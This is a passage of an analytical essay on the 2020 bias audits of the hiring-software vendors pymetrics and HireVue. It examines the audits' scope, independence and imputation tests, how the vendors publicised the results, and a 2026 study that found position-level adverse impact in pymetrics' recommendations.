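pymetrics relied on a manual review to close this gap. The data scientist had to answer a checklist of more than 100 questions, copy in figures such as each group's pass rate, and explain in writing any significant departure from the standard procedure. A second data scientist then reviewed the notebook and the checklist before release. pymetrics could have automated much of this, but it wanted its staff to stop and justify their work. The auditors judged that the review gave "a reasonable level of assurance" against carelessness and against a rogue employee, who would now need an accomplice.

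That conclusion seems right, but the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence about the code. The auditors describe how the review works, but they don't describe testing it, for example by planting a faulty model to see whether the second reviewer would notice. They also noted that their opinion depended on who they imagined might cheat, such as a client that wanted pymetrics' approval for biased hiring. If pymetrics itself wanted to release a model that had failed, a second employee would be much less of an obstacle.

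### The test of missing data

Last, the auditors asked whether any step in preparing the data could make a biased model look fair, concentrating on how pymetrics filled in missing values. If one group has more missing values than the others, filling them with the overall median makes the groups look more alike than they really are, and a model could pass the bias test when it should have failed.

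The auditors found both conditions that would make this a problem. Of the 10,786 people in the bias group, about a quarter were missing at least one feature. Black players had a different pattern of missing features from every other ethnic group and tended to be missing more. The groups also played differently. Depending on the statistical test, men and women differed significantly on 30% to 47% of the features, and about 18% to 33% of the comparisons between ethnic groups showed a significant difference. So the median could easily be a poor guess at how a particular person would have played.

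To measure how poorly pymetrics' method of filling gaps with the median worked, the auditors took the 8,120 players with no missing results, deleted between 10% and 50% of their results at random, and tried to fill them in with seven methods. They then compared the filled-in values with the real ones. The median was the least accurate. The most accurate method was a decision tree, which predicts a missing value from the player's other results.

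However, the poor guesses hardly mattered for the model that pymetrics had chosen for this client. When the auditors filled the gaps in the bias group with each of the better methods, the minimum bias ratio barely changed at cut-offs below the 90th percentile, and the model still satisfied the four-fifths rule at cut-offs up to the 80th.

This is probably because the ratio depends only on who scores above the cut-off. Three-quarters of the players had no gaps, so filling gaps differently did not change their results. Someone who had skipped most of one game still had results from the others, so their total score would often change only a little, and that would affect the ratio only if it moved them across the cut-off. A model that had passed would start to fail only if these changes affected one group much more than another.

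The result therefore supports the pass, but it does not show that using the median harmed no applicant. Some people near a cut-off might have received a different recommendation under a better method, and the ratio does not identify them. The ratio also leaves out players whom pymetrics removed for missing more than two games. The auditors found a weak but statistically significant difference between Black players and both Asian and white players in how many whole games they missed. HireVue's ratios similarly left out people who abandoned the assessment.

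The result also suggests that the model's ratio fell below 0.8 at the 90th percentile. This would not violate pymetrics' guarantee, which covered only the 50th and 70th percentiles. But an employer with many applicants and few openings may want to see only the top tenth, and neither the guarantee nor the audit would cover that cutoff.

Finally, the auditors trained new models on data with the gaps filled in better, to see whether pymetrics could improve on its own model. They called the decision tree model the fairest overall because its ratio at the 80th percentile was clearly higher than the original's. But it identified only 68% of the high performers, against 75% for pymetrics' model. A model based on another method, extra trees, had similar ratios to the original and identified 77%. The auditors thought this method might be the best choice, but warned that the results came from a single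 client's data and might not hold elsewhere.

The auditors later described the same exercise differently in a paper they wrote with pymetrics employees. Wilson and colleagues wrote that they were unable to find a model that outperformed the original "in terms of fairness or predictive performance", and omitted the results for brevity. This is hard to reconcile with the audit report, in which the auditors had found a fairer model and suggested a different way of filling gaps. They may have meant that no alternative was better in both respects, or that the improvements were too small to count. The pass does not depend on this point, and the paper states that pymetrics did not materially alter the results of the audit. But a reader of the paper alone would not learn about the fairer model or the auditors' suggestion.

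### How far the evidence reached

The auditors concluded that pymetrics had "passed", subject to the limits they had set out. Seven finished notebooks is a small sample for a company with more than 600 active client engagements, but data scientists started from the same template each time, so a few notebooks can reveal a lot about the code. They are less informative about departures from the template. If data scientists had cut corners in one project out of five, a random sample of five would still miss it about a third of the time (0.8 to the power of 5 is 0.33). Pymetrics also drew the sample itself. The auditors assumed that the company was acting in good faith, and checked this mainly by watching one of its data scientists build and release a model in a live demonstration.

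A more serious limit is that the auditors had the data behind only one finished project. They therefore published impact ratios only for that client's original model and the variants they trained themselves. The contract had provided for five held-out sets of real candidates' data for bias testing, but the auditors describe only one bias group. They base their statement that pymetrics' process "does result in models that conform to the four-fifths rule" on their reading of the code and on experiments with one client's data. They did not recalculate the ratios for a range of models in use.

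The auditors were most concerned about whether the bias group resembled real applicants, which they said they could not audit directly. pymetrics drew the group from more than 600,000 past players and matched it for language, for phone or web use, and occasionally for region. The auditors do not mention matching by occupation, so a bias group for a warehouse job could include many people who had applied for jobs in finance.

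The contract partly addressed this problem by providing for Wilson to query the company's database, with pymetrics' help, and verify that the bias group was drawn at random. Neither the report nor the paper describes such a check. That check would have ruled out a hand-picked bias group, but even a random sample from the wrong population is a poor guide to a particular employer's applicants.

The auditors relied on information from pymetrics to judge how representative its pool of players was. One worry was that people who volunteer their gender and ethnicity might differ from those who don't. Pymetrics said that more than 75% of players completed the demographic survey. It had also compared its records with those of four clients, covering about 40,000 people, about 5,600 of whom appeared in both. People were more willing to disclose their demographics to pymetrics than to the employer, and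 this was consistent across groups. The other worry was that the pool reflected whichever employers had happened to hire pymetrics. The company reported that it had players in 191 countries, with about 40% of players in the US, and models for 16 of the 23 major occupational groups in a standard US classification. The auditors found this somewhat reassuring but no guarantee.

They added that their concern was valid "only up to a point", because back-testing would catch any model that failed on real applicants. That is a reasonable view of how the system should work, but they had not audited the back-testing. They were therefore relying on an unaudited step to address the biggest weakness in the part they examined.

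### How independent was the audit?

In most practical respects, the auditors were about as independent as a commissioned auditor can be. They designed and ran their own tests, had the final say over their report, and could have published a damning result. They also had a reputation to protect, since the team was known for auditing Google, Uber, Amazon and Facebook, and Wilson's group often audited companies without their permission. To its credit, pymetrics chose auditors who knew how to find problems.

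The auditors had much less freedom to choose the question. The contract defined fairness by two conditions: every model ready for release has an impact ratio of at least 0.8, and pymetrics releases no model that it cannot bring up to this level. The company already claimed to meet both. Its software searched for models that satisfied the rule, and the audit tested whether the search and the final check worked. Pymetrics would have failed only if its code had a bug or a loophole, or if it had described its product falsely. It knew its own code, so it had good reason to expect a pass before it signed. A vendor with doubts about its code could have decided not to invite auditors.

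The auditors argue in their defence that an audit needs a clear standard, fixed in advance. They wrote that theirs succeeded largely because pymetrics had already documented practices that outsiders could objectively check. The standard was also more than a marketing claim, since it came from federal regulators. This defence has considerable merit. Auditors who bring their own definition of fairness can end up arguing with the company about values, and readers may not be able to tell whether the product failed or the two sides just disagreed. Checking a public claim against the code is also worthwhile because vendors do make false claims, and Raghavan and colleagues had found a year earlier that outsiders could verify very little of what vendors said.

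But the auditors could have tested pymetrics against the four-fifths rule and also reported the ratios for Black women, or at the 90th percentile, without judging whether either passed. The report already covers a range of cut-offs in its section on missing data, so it would not have needed a new method. The agreement not to evaluate combinations of groups, made before the auditors had seen any data, ruled out reporting the ratios for Black women.

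pymetrics itself did not claim that the rule was the last word on fairness. Its chief executive, Frida Polli, told Fortune (2019) before the audit that it should be considered a "minimum standard for avoiding bias", and that most common hiring practices fail it. If she was right about those practices, then software that reliably enforces the rule could be an improvement on them. The auditors confirmed that pymetrics' standard process enforced it on the company's own test group.

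## What did the vendors disclose, and how did they publicize the results?

pymetrics' auditors published their own report and the contract for the audit. HireVue itself released ORCAA's report, set conditions for reading it, and announced it in words that made the audit sound broader than it was.

### HireVue's wording beside ORCAA's

HireVue (2021) announced the result in a press release on 12 January, four weeks after the date on ORCAA's report. Zuloaga (2021) gave a longer account the same day in *Industry leadership*, a post on the company's blog.

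| | ORCAA's report | Press release | Blog post |
|---|---|---|---|
| What works "as advertised" | "The assessments" | "[HireVue] assessments" | "The HireVue assessments" |
| The use case | "not necessarily common or representative" | "a representative use case" | "a representative pre-built assessment" |
| Custom assessments | Not covered | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Problems found | Ethnic gaps in who got a human reviewer, signs of uneven dropout, unfinished work on accents | None mentioned | Unspecified "focus areas" |
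| Facial analysis | Gone from new models; older models lose it at their annual review | Removed from "all of its new assessments" | Removed from new models, and no visual analysis "going forward" |

ORCAA's report is about pre-built assessments for early-career candidates, so "the assessments" can only mean those. HireVue replaced "The" with its own name in square brackets. Such brackets normally mark an editor's clarification, as "[Pre-built] assessments" would have been, but "[HireVue] assessments" broadens the claim to every assessment the company sells, including the custom ones that ORCAA had not examined. Zuloaga left out the brackets, so her readers could not tell that anyone had changed the sentence.

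ORCAA stated the audit's limits clearly on the opening pages of its report, but it named neither the product nor the use case in the sentence stating its main finding. This made it easier than necessary for a client to quote the finding without the limits.

Zuloaga's other quotation from ORCAA also omits a word. ORCAA wrote that "much fairness work" is continual improvement rather than a checklist from regulators, right after noting that some legal standards are clear and easier to audit. The blog post begins the sentence with "Fairness work", which makes it a claim about all such work. The omission may have been careless, since the post also gets the title of O'Neil's book wrong, but it suits a company that regulators might want to hold to a checklist.

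The word "representative" caused the most argument. Zuloaga defended it to The Markup, saying that the chosen case had "substantial overlap with the assessments most HireVue candidates go through". She could be right, since many of HireVue's assessments may use the same kinds of interview questions, games and models, whereas ORCAA was writing about the company's business overall. But a reader who sees "representative" will assume that the result applies to the products ORCAA didn't examine.

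HireVue could have made a better argument: ORCAA had asked for a challenging case, and a product that handles a hard case will probably handle easier ones. But HireVue would then have had to present the case as unusual. The argument also wouldn't cover custom assessments, because their main risk is learning from biased performance reviews, and the case ORCAA examined didn't involve that risk.

HireVue's word "representative" soon appeared in the trade press. SHRM's *HireVue Discontinues Facial Analysis Screening*, an article for human resources professionals, reported that the audit covered "a representative use case" and was not comprehensive, and said that "the firm clarified" this. If the firm is ORCAA, as the sentence suggests, then readers who buy this kind of software were told that the auditor had endorsed a description it had warned against.

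### Why announce the end of facial analysis at the same time?

HireVue announced in the same press release that it had dropped facial analysis, its most criticized feature. It did not attribute the decision to the audit. The paragraph on facial analysis begins with "Independently", and Zuloaga's begins with "Separately". According to SHRM, HireVue had discontinued the feature in March 2020, a month before ORCAA started work.

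The company was also fairly careful to limit the announcement to new assessments, but further down her post Zuloaga wrote more loosely that HireVue would not use "any visual analysis in our pre-hire algorithms going forward". ORCAA had reported a month earlier that HireVue was still removing the feature from older models one by one, as each came up for its annual review. An applicant in early 2021 could therefore still be assessed by a model that scored facial movements.

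Even with these qualifications, announcing the audit and the end of facial monitoring together helped HireVue. Kahn's article ran under a headline in which HireVue dropped facial monitoring "amid" an audit. ORCAA had not prompted the change, nor had it investigated the complaints about facial analysis and cleared the company, but a reader could easily conclude that it had done one or the other. It recorded some concerns about the feature, such as that the software would flag candidates with head or face coverings for human review more often than others, but it described no test of whether the models that used facial data treated groups equally.

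In its press release, HireVue attributed the decision to advances in language processing, which it said had left visual analysis with little to add. Parker, the chief executive, was franker in VentureBeat's *What algorithm auditing startups need to succeed*, where he said the decision followed negative news coverage as well as an internal assessment. He said the feature's benefit "wasn't enough to justify the concern it was causing".

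Zuloaga told Kahn that nonverbal data contributed about 0.25% of a model's predictive power in most cases, and 4% for jobs with a lot of customer contact. These figures are far below the 10% to 30% of a score that HireVue had earlier attributed to facial expressions, but the two sets of figures may measure different things. Zuloaga told SHRM that what people say and what their faces do often "align closely". If so, HireVue could have based a good part of a score on facial data and still gained almost no predictive power beyond what the words provided.

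### Who could read the report, and who could discuss it?

HireVue's press release linked to ORCAA's report, but readers had to accept an agreement before downloading it. Alex Engler, a fellow at Brookings, criticized the announcement in the magazine Fast Company. In *The Reason Auditors Are Struggling To Hold AI Accountable*, a repost of that article, Engler (2021) wrote that he would have quoted the relevant passages but had been forced to agree "not to share the document in any way". VentureBeat also reported that readers had to sign a legal agreement.

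The condition mattered because the dispute was about wording. If Engler could have quoted a single line from ORCAA, that the use case was "not necessarily common or representative", his readers could have judged HireVue's version for themselves. Instead, he could only say that the report didn't support that version and tell readers to download their own copy.

The agreement did not keep the report's contents secret. VentureBeat summarized the report, and a week after the announcement Kahn told his readers about the short answers and the open question of accents, neither of which HireVue had mentioned in its press release or blog post. Journalists who made the effort could correct HireVue's account, but most employers and applicants would have seen only the press coverage, where they had to choose between HireVue's description and a critic's paraphrase.

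O'Neil, who was best placed to settle the matter, declined to comment to Engler and told The Markup that she could not comment on the HireVue audit. "Could not" suggests a duty of confidentiality, which would be normal. The Markup reported that nondisclosure agreements almost always cover audit reports, but the terms between ORCAA and HireVue are not public.

ORCAA also had commercial reasons not to publicly correct HireVue's press release. HireVue had announced that the two would "continue to collaborate" on its products, so ORCAA could expect more work from the company. O'Neil told The Markup that she most often loses a job because the potential client's lawyers fear an audit will find a problem the company can't fix. An auditor known for publicly contradicting clients would presumably lose even more jobs.

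Appel, ORCAA's chief strategist, told VentureBeat that people with complaints about how the results came out should see the lack of legal requirements as one of the causes. He suggested requiring companies to disclose audit reports the way listed companies disclose financial statements. He did not defend or criticize HireVue's wording.

### The critics and HireVue's reply

Engler accused HireVue of using "a partial quote and misleading phrasing" to suggest that ORCAA had found no bias in any of the company's assessments. He pointed out that the audit left out the products critics had attacked, which analysed faces or predicted job performance. He also objected to HireVue's claim that it had acted "proactively" on facial analysis, since the decision came after widespread criticism and EPIC's complaint. He noted that HireVue took credit for its expert advisory board without mentioning that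 Suresh Venkatasubramanian, the board's specialist in AI fairness, had quit in 2019 over the company's resistance to dropping video analysis.

Engler was right about the quotation and the scope. He had less support for his claim that ORCAA's report makes clear the firm had proposed a more holistic examination. ORCAA wrote only that it had encouraged HireVue to pick a challenging use case, and Zuloaga said the narrow focus was ORCAA's own idea.

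Engler thought the underlying cause was that companies gain little from honest scrutiny. Amazon once built a hiring algorithm that discriminated against women, found the problem itself and scrapped the project. He wrote that people remember the sexist algorithm and may forget that Amazon discovered the bias. A company that learns from this will publicize good audit results and avoid looking for bad ones. Engler acknowledged that the audit may have helped HireVue improve its product.

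Liz O'Sullivan, co-founder of the AI monitoring company Arthur, blamed HireVue rather than its auditor, ORCAA. She told The Markup that by turning ORCAA's "very thoughtful analysis into marketing collateral", HireVue was "undermining the legitimacy of the whole field". Arthur works in that field, so she had a stake in its reputation, but that is also a reason to take her complaint seriously. If buyers learn that a favourable audit can mean very little, careful auditors lose business along with careless ones.

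HireVue did not reply to Engler before his deadline. It later told The Markup that it had been transparent, because the report was publicly available and the press release specified that the audit covered one scenario. Parker told VentureBeat that HireVue had not mischaracterized the results and that he was proud of them.

This defence is partly right. Anyone who accepted the agreement could read the report, and the press release does mention early-career candidates. But HireVue mentioned that scope only to call it representative, which implies that the limit doesn't matter. Someone who read only the press release would get a false idea of what ORCAA had examined.

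HireVue still deserves credit for releasing a document that contradicted its own press release. Kahn raised the possibility that the audit was partly damage control, but also called the company a pioneer and said other businesses should follow its example. In the blog post, Zuloaga promised the results of further audits in the coming months, and by April 2021 HireVue had published Landers's review, including its pointed criticisms. In 2023 HireVue announced another outside bias audit, by DCI Consulting Group. It would cover combinations of race and gender, which pymetrics' auditors had agreed to leave out.

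### What pymetrics' auditors posted

Wilson posted the contract, the nondisclosure agreement, his non-competition agreement, the budget and the work plan for the pymetrics audit on his own website, along with what he called a "lightly redacted" version of the final report. Nothing comparable exists for ORCAA's audit, so outsiders still argue about who chose its scope.

The auditors also wrote their report in a way that makes it hard to quote misleadingly. In the opening summary, Wilson and colleagues list what they did not examine before they give any results. They state the verdict and its conditions in the same sentence, writing that pymetrics "passed this audit, subject to the qualifications and limitations" set out in the report. A company could still quote only the first half of that sentence, but it would have to leave out the conditions knowingly.

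The auditors redacted one section, which explains in detail how pymetrics trains its models, at the company's request and as the contract allowed. The redaction doesn't hide any of the findings, and it is incomplete, since a later section still names the search method that the software uses. A notice in place of the missing text refers readers to a "sanitized" account in a paper that the auditors wrote with pymetrics.

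### The joint paper

The contract had called only for a report, but after the audit the two sides agreed to also write a paper for a conference on fairness in computing in March 2021. Four of the paper's eight authors worked for pymetrics, including Polli, the chief executive.

Wilson and colleagues explain in a footnote that the auditors wrote the paper from their own perspective, and that pymetrics contributed to its "background, design, and discussion" but "did not materially author nor alter any audit methods or results". They add that pymetrics could review documents, but that the auditors kept "final editorial discretion".

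This is a clear and useful statement. But the background and the discussion are where a paper tells readers what a product is for and what the results mean. A comparison with the auditors' earlier report shows that several passages changed in ways that flatter the company:

- **The purpose of the product.** In the report, the auditors wrote that pymetrics' service is designed "to filter out applicants" before the interview. In the paper, it is designed "to surface the applicants with the greatest potential".
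- **Whose interests the standard serves.** The auditors warned in the report that relying on the four-fifths rule may put legal compliance above the values of everyone else, such as job seekers who care more about differential validity. In the paper, compliance may come before "other concepts of fairness", and the job seekers are gone.
- **What the auditors did not check.** Both texts exclude data privacy and cybersecurity from the audit. In the paper, the authors go on to say that pymetrics' security programme complies with an international standard and that an accredited body audits it twice a year.
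- **The title.** The report is called *Auditing the pymetrics Model Generation Process*, and the paper *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms*.

We don't know who made these changes, and the auditors may have been happy with all of them. "Filter out" and "surface" describe the same sorting, the first by who is removed and the second by who is put forward. None of the changes affects a reported number, but the paper also leaves out the fairer alternative model that the auditors described in their report. The paper repeats nearly all the limits on the audit and went through peer review.

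Still, the changes all go in the same direction, and most are in the parts pymetrics contributed to. An auditor can keep full control of the methods and results while the company influences how readers understand them. The report is the better place to start for anyone who wants the auditors' own view.

### How pymetrics used the result

The contract also required each side to get written approval before using the other's name in advertising or news releases, except in an initial press release and in accurate factual statements about their relationship. This protected the university's name more than the findings, but it would have given Northeastern grounds to object to at least some kinds of misuse.

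pymetrics does not seem to have issued a press release about the result like HireVue's. Polli brought it up in the press instead. In Axios' *Taming the wild west of AI-based hiring*, she supported a New York law on hiring software and mentioned that pymetrics had hired a Northeastern team to audit its tests. By Axios' paraphrase, the purpose was to ensure the tests "didn't produce a disparate impact on race or gender". That overstates what the auditors could ensure. They had checked how pymetrics builds and tests a model before release, and disparate impact is something that happens to real applicants afterwards.

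In its white paper, pymetrics compared an AI audit to the safety tests of a new car "before someone drives it". A carmaker tests a design and then sells thousands of identical cars, but pymetrics built a new model for each job. The Northeastern team had inspected the process pymetrics used to build models and one of those models.

The company also campaigned for more openness across the industry. In a 2021 press release about FAIRTEST, its proposal to have all automated hiring tools examined for their effects on applicants, pymetrics explained what an impact ratio is and quoted Polli as saying that transparency was "long overdue". This fits with its decision to let the auditors publish so much, although the ratios published in the audit came from only one client's data.

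Critics of pymetrics focused more on the audit itself than on the company's wording. *Who audits the auditors*, a short news item on both cases, noted that the Northeastern team had not asked whether the software picks the best applicants. But it also reported that the audit had found the code "largely free of social biases". The auditors had tested only for direct discrimination and for compliance with one legal rule of thumb, so their result was much narrower than that. News coverage can therefore overstate an audit's findings even when the company has done nothing to inflate them.

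Later publicity for the product went further. Harver, which now owns pymetrics, hired the auditing firm BABL AI to meet the requirements of New York City's law on hiring software. In its introduction to BABL AI's *Summary of Bias Audit Results* (2025), Harver wrote that the findings indicate compliance with the requirements, "ensuring that our tools are fair and unbiased". Compliance with an audit requirement doesn't ensure that a tool is fair or unbiased. Harver's claim went beyond the audit's result, as HireVue's had when it extended a result for one use case to all its products.

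The two 2020 audits compare as follows.

| | HireVue (ORCAA) | pymetrics (Northeastern) |
|---|---|---|
| Who set the scope | HireVue and ORCAA together, though accounts differ on who wanted what | pymetrics and the university, in a contract built around the company's own fairness claim |
| Who paid | HireVue; the fee is not public | pymetrics, $104,465 to the university |
| What the public could read | An eight-page report, after agreeing not to share it | The report with one section redacted, the contract and related agreements, the budget, the work plan and a joint paper |
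| Who spoke for the result | Parker and Zuloaga; O'Neil declined to comment | The auditors in their own report, the auditors and company staff in the joint paper, and Polli in the press |

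## Did pymetrics' fairness guarantee hold in real hiring?

pymetrics guaranteed that its models satisfied the four-fifths rule before release, but the Northeastern auditors had not checked what happened once real applicants used them. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, did so with about four million of the company's recommendations. When they pooled all the recommendations, every racial group passed the four-fifths rule. When they examined each position separately, about one in ten of those they could test showed adverse impact against Black applicants.

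### Four million recommendations

The researchers, from Stanford, Chapman and Northeastern universities, obtained pymetrics' records of 4,197,168 applications. About 3.4 million people had submitted them for 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. Most of the jobs were white-collar, but about one application in eight was for manual work such as moving materials in a warehouse.

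The records contain the model's score for each application and the self-reported race of about 40% of applicants. The researchers counted a score above 0.5 as "recommend" and anything lower as "do not recommend". On average, pymetrics recommended 58% of a position's applicants. The researchers treat the other 42% as rejected, because the average position drew 2,404 applications, too many for an employer to read.

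A position counted as having adverse impact against a group if the group's impact ratio was below 0.8 and the gap was statistically significant. The analysis covered only positions where at least 30 applicants had reported their race.

| Group | Share recommended, all positions pooled | Positions tested | Adverse impact before correction | Adverse impact after correction | Share of the group's applications that went to those positions |
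|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 53.3% | 883 | 75 (8.5%) | 47 (5.32%) | 14.74% |
| Black | 52.5% | 772 | 136 (17.6%) | 82 (10.62%) | 25.87% |
| Hispanic | 56.8% | 748 | 46 (6.1%) | 6 (0.80%) | 1.56% |
| White | 58.3% | 877 | 17 (1.9%) | 4 (0.46%) | 0.82% |

The pooled ratio for Black applicants is 52.5 / 58.3 = 0.90, well above the threshold. An earlier analysis by pymetrics' own staff also found no disparity large enough to prompt legal scrutiny.

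The "correction" in the table limits false alarms. Even if two groups have the same chance of passing, luck will sometimes produce a gap that looks significant, and testing hundreds of positions will produce many such gaps. The researchers used the Benjamini-Hochberg correction, which ranks the results by p-value, the probability that chance alone would produce a gap at least that large. With 1,000 tests, it compares the smallest p-value with 0.00005, the second smallest with 0.0001 and the hundredth with 0.005, instead of comparing them all with the usual 0.05. It then accepts as significant every result up to the last one that falls below its threshold. This should keep false alarms to about 5% of the accepted results.

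Chance could still explain part of the gaps, because the four-fifths rule compares each group with the group that had the highest selection rate for that position, and a small group can have the highest rate by luck. But most of the gaps were too large for this to be the main explanation. If pymetrics had recommended Black applicants to the 82 positions at the same rate as the most-selected group, another 11,513 of their 39,986 applications would have been recommended, a gap of about 29 percentage points. Even if the most-selected group had passed every time, a gap of that size would mean a ratio of 0.71, below the rule's threshold of 0.8. For Asian applicants, the shortfall was 29,320 out of 115,317 applications, or about 25 points.

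The 82 positions are about a tenth of those tested but received a quarter of Black applicants' applications. They drew almost 490 Black applications each, roughly three times as many as the rest. This is partly because a gap is easier to detect when more people apply. But counting positions still understates how many people the problem affected. About 31% of Black applicants and 19% of Asian applicants applied to at least one position with adverse impact against their group.

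The researchers found far less adverse impact by gender, with 17 positions disadvantaging women and one disadvantaging men. They also examined combinations of gender and race, which pymetrics' auditors had agreed to leave out. The pooled recommendation rates were 53% for Black women and 52% for Black men, so the separate race and gender ratios did not hide a disadvantage specific to Black women overall. But 44% of Black women's applications and 35% of Black men's went to positions with adverse impact against their group. Both figures exceed the 26% for Black applicants as a whole, partly because splitting people into more groups tends to raise the highest group's recommendation rate.

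### How pooling hides a gap

In an invented case, 100 White and 100 Black applicants apply to each of two positions.

| | White applicants passed | Black applicants passed | Black rate divided by White rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position A | 60 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 0.67 |
| Position B | 50 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 1.20 |
| Pooled | 110 of 200 | 100 of 200 | 0.91 |

Position A fails the four-fifths rule, and its gap of 0.20 is statistically significant. The researchers' test divides that gap by the gap that chance would typically produce with these numbers, about 0.07. The result is 2.8, above the threshold of 1.96. Position B passes because the White rate there is 0.83 times the Black rate. Pooling the two positions lets the Black applicants who did well at B offset those who did badly at A, although they are different people applying for different jobs.

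Pooling can also produce a gap that doesn't exist at any single position. Suppose one job accepts 80% of its applicants and another accepts 40%, regardless of race. If 80 of 100 White applicants apply for the first job, 80 of 100 Black applicants apply for the second, and the rest apply for the other job, 72 White and 48 Black applicants pass. The pooled ratio of Black to White pass rates is 0.67, even though each employer accepted both groups at the same rate.

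Averaging the positions' ratios can also hide adverse impact in individual positions. For example, nine positions at 0.95 and one at 0.60 would average 0.92. Bommasani and colleagues report a ratio of 0.84 for Black applicants, which appears to be such an average and is above the 0.8 threshold. Grouping positions by occupation also hid most of the adverse impact. In business and finance jobs, the ratio for Black applicants was 0.83, although 14% of the positions tested had adverse impact against them. The ratio fell below the threshold only in architecture and engineering, where it was 0.65 for Black applicants and 0.79 for Asian applicants. That category included no more than ten tested positions for either group.

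The researchers argue that it is fair to hold pymetrics to the stricter, position-level test because US guidelines define adverse impact job by job. They call the pooled approach "an improper, or at minimum an incomplete, interpretation". Pooling is practical because many positions have too few applicants for a reliable test, and New York City's rules for hiring software accept pooled vendor data. But an employer's legal exposure comes from its own jobs, so a bank whose model disadvantages Black applicants isn't protected if a warehouse company's model favours them.

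pymetrics had itself endorsed testing by position. The 2020 audit report by Wilson and colleagues quotes the company's manual, which told staff to start with the data for one position and location, calculate the ratios, and then repeat the process for every other combination. The researchers were therefore applying roughly the standard that pymetrics had written down for itself.

### Does this contradict the 2020 audit?

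The 2020 auditors tested models on the bias group before release, while Bommasani and colleagues examined the people who actually applied. A model can pass the first test and fail the second if applicants play the games differently from the bias group. The auditors had acknowledged this risk, and their audit excluded back-testing, which was meant to catch such models. The new results therefore do not show that the auditors made a mistake.

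Other explanations are possible. pymetrics used 555 models for the 1,746 positions, so a model often served more than one group of applicants, and 42 models served more than one company. A model that passed its pre-release test could have passed at one position and failed at another. Some clients had customised models, which the audit did not cover, and some models were probably built with earlier or later versions of the code than the one the auditors read. Bommasani and colleagues could not see how pymetrics had developed each model, so they could not tell how much each of these factors mattered.

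Bommasani and colleagues describe the audit inaccurately on their study's web page, where they link to the audit paper as an example of earlier work that found little adverse impact because it treated the vendor's data as a whole. That describes pymetrics' own analysis of its applicants, but the auditors never pooled real applicants' results. In a footnote to the study itself, the researchers write more accurately that the auditors found the seven models they inspected "were constrained to avoid adverse impact during training".

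The study is stronger evidence about the audit's scope. The auditors had not tested whether a model would treat an employer's own applicants fairly, which is what an employer wants to know. Buyers may not have noticed this gap. Sarah Bana, who co-wrote the study, said in Smith's *Q&A* (2026) that the amount of bias surprised her because she had expected pymetrics' algorithms to be an example of best practice. She added that when people read that a product has passed an audit, they "tend to take that finding at face value".

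Even the five sets of real candidates' data that the 2020 contract had provided for might not have been enough to reveal adverse impact. If the auditors had tested five positions chosen at random, each with a 10.62% chance of showing adverse impact against Black applicants, they would have had about a 43% chance of finding at least one such position (1 − 0.8938⁵). They would have needed data from many more positions to estimate how often models failed.

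We also can't tell from the study whether pymetrics carried out the back-testing it had promised. The researchers report one result per position for the whole period, so the company might have found and replaced some of the failing models without this being visible in the results. But the audit report describes back-testing as annual, and a model can reject thousands of people in the year between tests. Any checks pymetrics ran did not prevent the disparities at these 82 positions.

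We also don't know what caused the gaps. Bana told Smith she guesses that some behaviour in the games works as a proxy for race, though the study has no causal evidence for this. Her example was the balloon game, which measures appetite for risk. She said risk aversion can look very different in someone at the poverty line. The auditors' finding that ethnic groups played differently on some features gives her idea some support. Bana also suspected that many clients trained their models on workforces that were not very diverse.

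### Rejection from every job

Bommasani and colleagues set out to study a different problem, which they call algorithmic monoculture. If many employers use the same vendor, they may all reject the same people. Because pymetrics reused an applicant's game results for up to 330 days, someone who applied to several of its clients in a year usually played the games only once.

About 84% of applicants applied only once. Among people who applied to exactly four positions, 10% were recommended for none of them. If each position had independently rejected half of its applicants, a higher rate than the actual average, only about 6% would have been rejected from all four. Only 522 people applied to ten positions, and 4% of them, about 21 people, were rejected from all ten.

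The researchers also asked pymetrics to run a random sample of applicants through 495 of its models. Each of the 939 applicants with usable results passed at least 52 of them. But when the researchers limited each person to models for jobs that similar applicants had sought, a person needed 25 applications to bring the chance of being rejected every time below 0.1%, compared with ten if the models' decisions had been independent.

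It is less clear that this pattern is peculiar to algorithms. For comparison, the researchers used an experiment in which economists sent 83,000 invented résumés to 108 large US companies. The researchers found that rejections from different companies overlapped about as much as chance would predict. But the economists had designed the résumés to be about equally appealing, and the researchers treated résumés with the same name and a few other matching details as one applicant. Real people differ much more, and every human recruiter might reject someone with a weak résumé too. Either way, an audit of one client's model could not have detected the problem, because that requires comparing the same person's results across employers.

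### The limits of the evidence

Most applicants' race is missing from the data. Employers could decide whether pymetrics collected it, and their choices probably explain much of the gap, because the company had told its auditors that over 75% of players completed its demographic survey. The researchers expect that they have undercounted the positions and people affected. They are right about the totals, but the percentages could be too high or too low, because nobody knows whether the 974 positions without a test for Black applicants resemble the 772 that had one.

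The cut-off of 0.5 is another simplification. pymetrics recommended it to the researchers, but some clients received results in three or five categories. An employer that interviewed only "Highly Recommended" applicants was using a stricter cut-off, for which the study does not report ratios. pymetrics had guaranteed a ratio of at least 0.8 at both the 50th and 70th percentiles, and the guarantee at the 70th remains untested on real applicants. The researchers also do not know whom employers interviewed or hired.

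Many of the applicants were outside the United States. Only 16% listed the United States as their country, more than half listed no country, and London was the most common city. Bana told Smith that some of the positions in earlier research were overseas and may not have been subject to US employment law, but the same is true of her own data. The four-fifths rule is still a reasonable yardstick for those jobs, though failing it there does not imply legal risk in the United States.

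Even for American jobs, adverse impact is grounds for an investigation and does not by itself prove illegal discrimination. The researchers had no data on whether the people pymetrics rejected would have done the job well, so they could not tell whether a fairer model would have served the employer equally well.

Most importantly for judging pymetrics, the researchers did not compare its models with what the same employers would otherwise have used. In *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026), their summary for Stanford HAI, they nevertheless write that the tools "increase racial bias". The study doesn't support that, because the models may have been fairer or less fair than recruiters reading résumés. They also write that 26% of Black applicants applied to positions where the system discriminated against them, but 26% is the share of applications, not applicants.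 Independent researchers can overstate their results too, although here anyone can check the summary against the full paper.

### An agreement without a veto

The researchers published the data agreement with their paper. Its terms closely resemble those of the 2020 audit. pymetrics again had 30 days to review a draft but no veto over the findings, and the researchers had to delete the data when the agreement ended.

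The agreement also let either side end the arrangement with 30 days' notice, so pymetrics could have cut off the researchers' access if it disliked the direction of their work. The researchers would still have had the right to publish. The company did not cut off access, and its data scientists helped the researchers understand the records.

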